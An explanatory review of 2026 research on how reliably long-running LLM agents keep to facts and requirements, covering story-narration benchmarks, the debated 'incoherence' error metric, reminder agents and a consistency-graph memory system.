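In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), one agent narrates an interactive story based on a film synopsis while another plays a character who can try anything. If a guard has the only key to a locked door, the player might steal it, break down the door or claim to have the key already. The narrator has to respond sensibly without contradicting the story so far, and reach certain plot points within 100 turns.

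The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a failure in only 42% of stories. Across models, 40 to 68% of stories ended in a factual contradiction. The failures must also include other problems, such as ignoring what the player did, because every model failed in at least 58% of stories but the lowest contradiction rate was 40%.

Very few runs avoided every problem and reached all the required plot points. Keeping the facts consistent is a safety property, so a reliable filter could in principle reject a contradictory sentence. Reaching the plot points is a liveness property, which such a filter can't ensure, because a narrator could describe the weather for 100 turns without contradicting anything or getting to the end of the story.

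### Whether longer runs fail less consistently

Some agents fail in the same way every time, while others fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how this changes as models reason and act for longer. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error.

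For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose there are two tests and the agent passes half of them on average. If it always passes the first and always fails the second, its incoherence is 0. If it passes each test on a random half of its attempts, its incoherence is 0.5.

In every setting the researchers examined, incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but length may still be a symptom, since a model may write more when it is unsure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion,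 and objects in particular to sorting questions by the amount of reasoning.

The word "incoherence" caused much of the controversy. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model can be almost entirely incoherent by this definition while making very few errors. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. The programming measure behaves the same way. For a single test that an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. An agent that passes 90% of the time is therefore nine times as "incoherent" as one that passes 10% of the time.

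The researchers accepted part of this criticism. In the comments on that post, they agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term and revised their blog post. They defended the measure itself, arguing that it describes the errors that remain, whatever their total. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

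For long runs, the main limitation is that the measure compares separate attempts at a task, whereas coherence here concerns the steps within one attempt. An agent would have high incoherence if it steadily followed a different unsuccessful strategy each time. The measure would also give low incoherence to an agent that drifts towards the same wrong goal on every attempt. The results therefore don't show that individual runs become less coherent as they get longer.

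Measuring incoherence is useful in practice because it indicates how much majority voting could help. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 had mixed results on about as many tasks as it failed every time. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its incoherence would be only about 17%. Majority voting also requires repeated attempts, which an agent running a real shop for a year can't make.

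### Reminders from a second agent

Another approach is to help the agent use what it already knows within a single run. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes agents that read a requirement early on and later violate it while fixing something else, even though the requirement may still be in their context. The study calls this "behavioral state decay". Its remedy is a second agent that watches the first, keeps notes and decides before each action whether to remind it of something.

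The notes cover requirements, facts about the environment, failed attempts and unfinished subgoals. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without reminders, but with reminders it was prompted to rely on the verified records.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved seven more of 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its reminders, improving from 37.6% to 45.9%. Opus 4.6 solved only two more when it wrote its own reminders. The difference suggests that Sonnet may have benefited from the stronger model's judgement as well as from the reminders themselves.

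The researchers also tried several versions of the second agent on 278 customer service conversations, with Sonnet doing the main work.

| What Sonnet received | Airline conversations completed | All conversations completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| Reminders from the notes when they seemed useful | 78.0% | 61.2% |
| A reminder from the notes at every step | 72.0% | 61.5% |
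| Reminders from an agent that kept no notes | 62.0% | 60.8% |
| All the notes at every step | 74.0% | 58.6% |

The evidence for the study's claim that selective reminders based on notes work best is weak. The three versions with reminders completed 170, 171 and 169 conversations in total. Selective reminders lead mainly when the airline, retail and telecom groups get equal weight, which gives the 50 airline conversations a large influence. The results support giving the agent some kind of reminder much more strongly than they support keeping notes or staying silent at the right moments. Bad advice can also lower performance. On another set of command-line tasks, reminders from a model with 27 billion parameters slightly lowered the main agent's score before that model was trained, and raised it only afterwards.

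Most of these reminders act as local constraints. A note that the airline doesn't allow changes to basic-economy tickets matters only when the agent is about to change one. The memory makes an old requirement available at the step where it applies, although the agent can still ignore it. For a rule this clear, a harness could block the change. Reminders are more useful for requirements that are hard to turn into code. The list of unfinished subgoals is closer to a stored plan, but the researchers discouraged the second agent from giving strategic advice or taking over the planning.

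Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, also leave planning to the main agent. Their system stores what happened during a run, together with its source. Before each decision, it selects a limited set of records and links them to the relevant requirements. The system raised GPT-5.6-luna's average success on three benchmarks from 44.5% to 50.2%. They do not claim that inconsistent records caused the failures of the agents without it.

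Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a fixed collection of documents. Success there rose from 62.4% to 73.5% with one model but fell from 68.2% to 62.7% with the other, DeepSeek-v4-flash. On shopping and travel tasks with many constraints, both models still succeeded only about 12% of the time. An agent can look up a hotel's price in a good record, but it still has to work out which combination of hotels and flights fits the budget.
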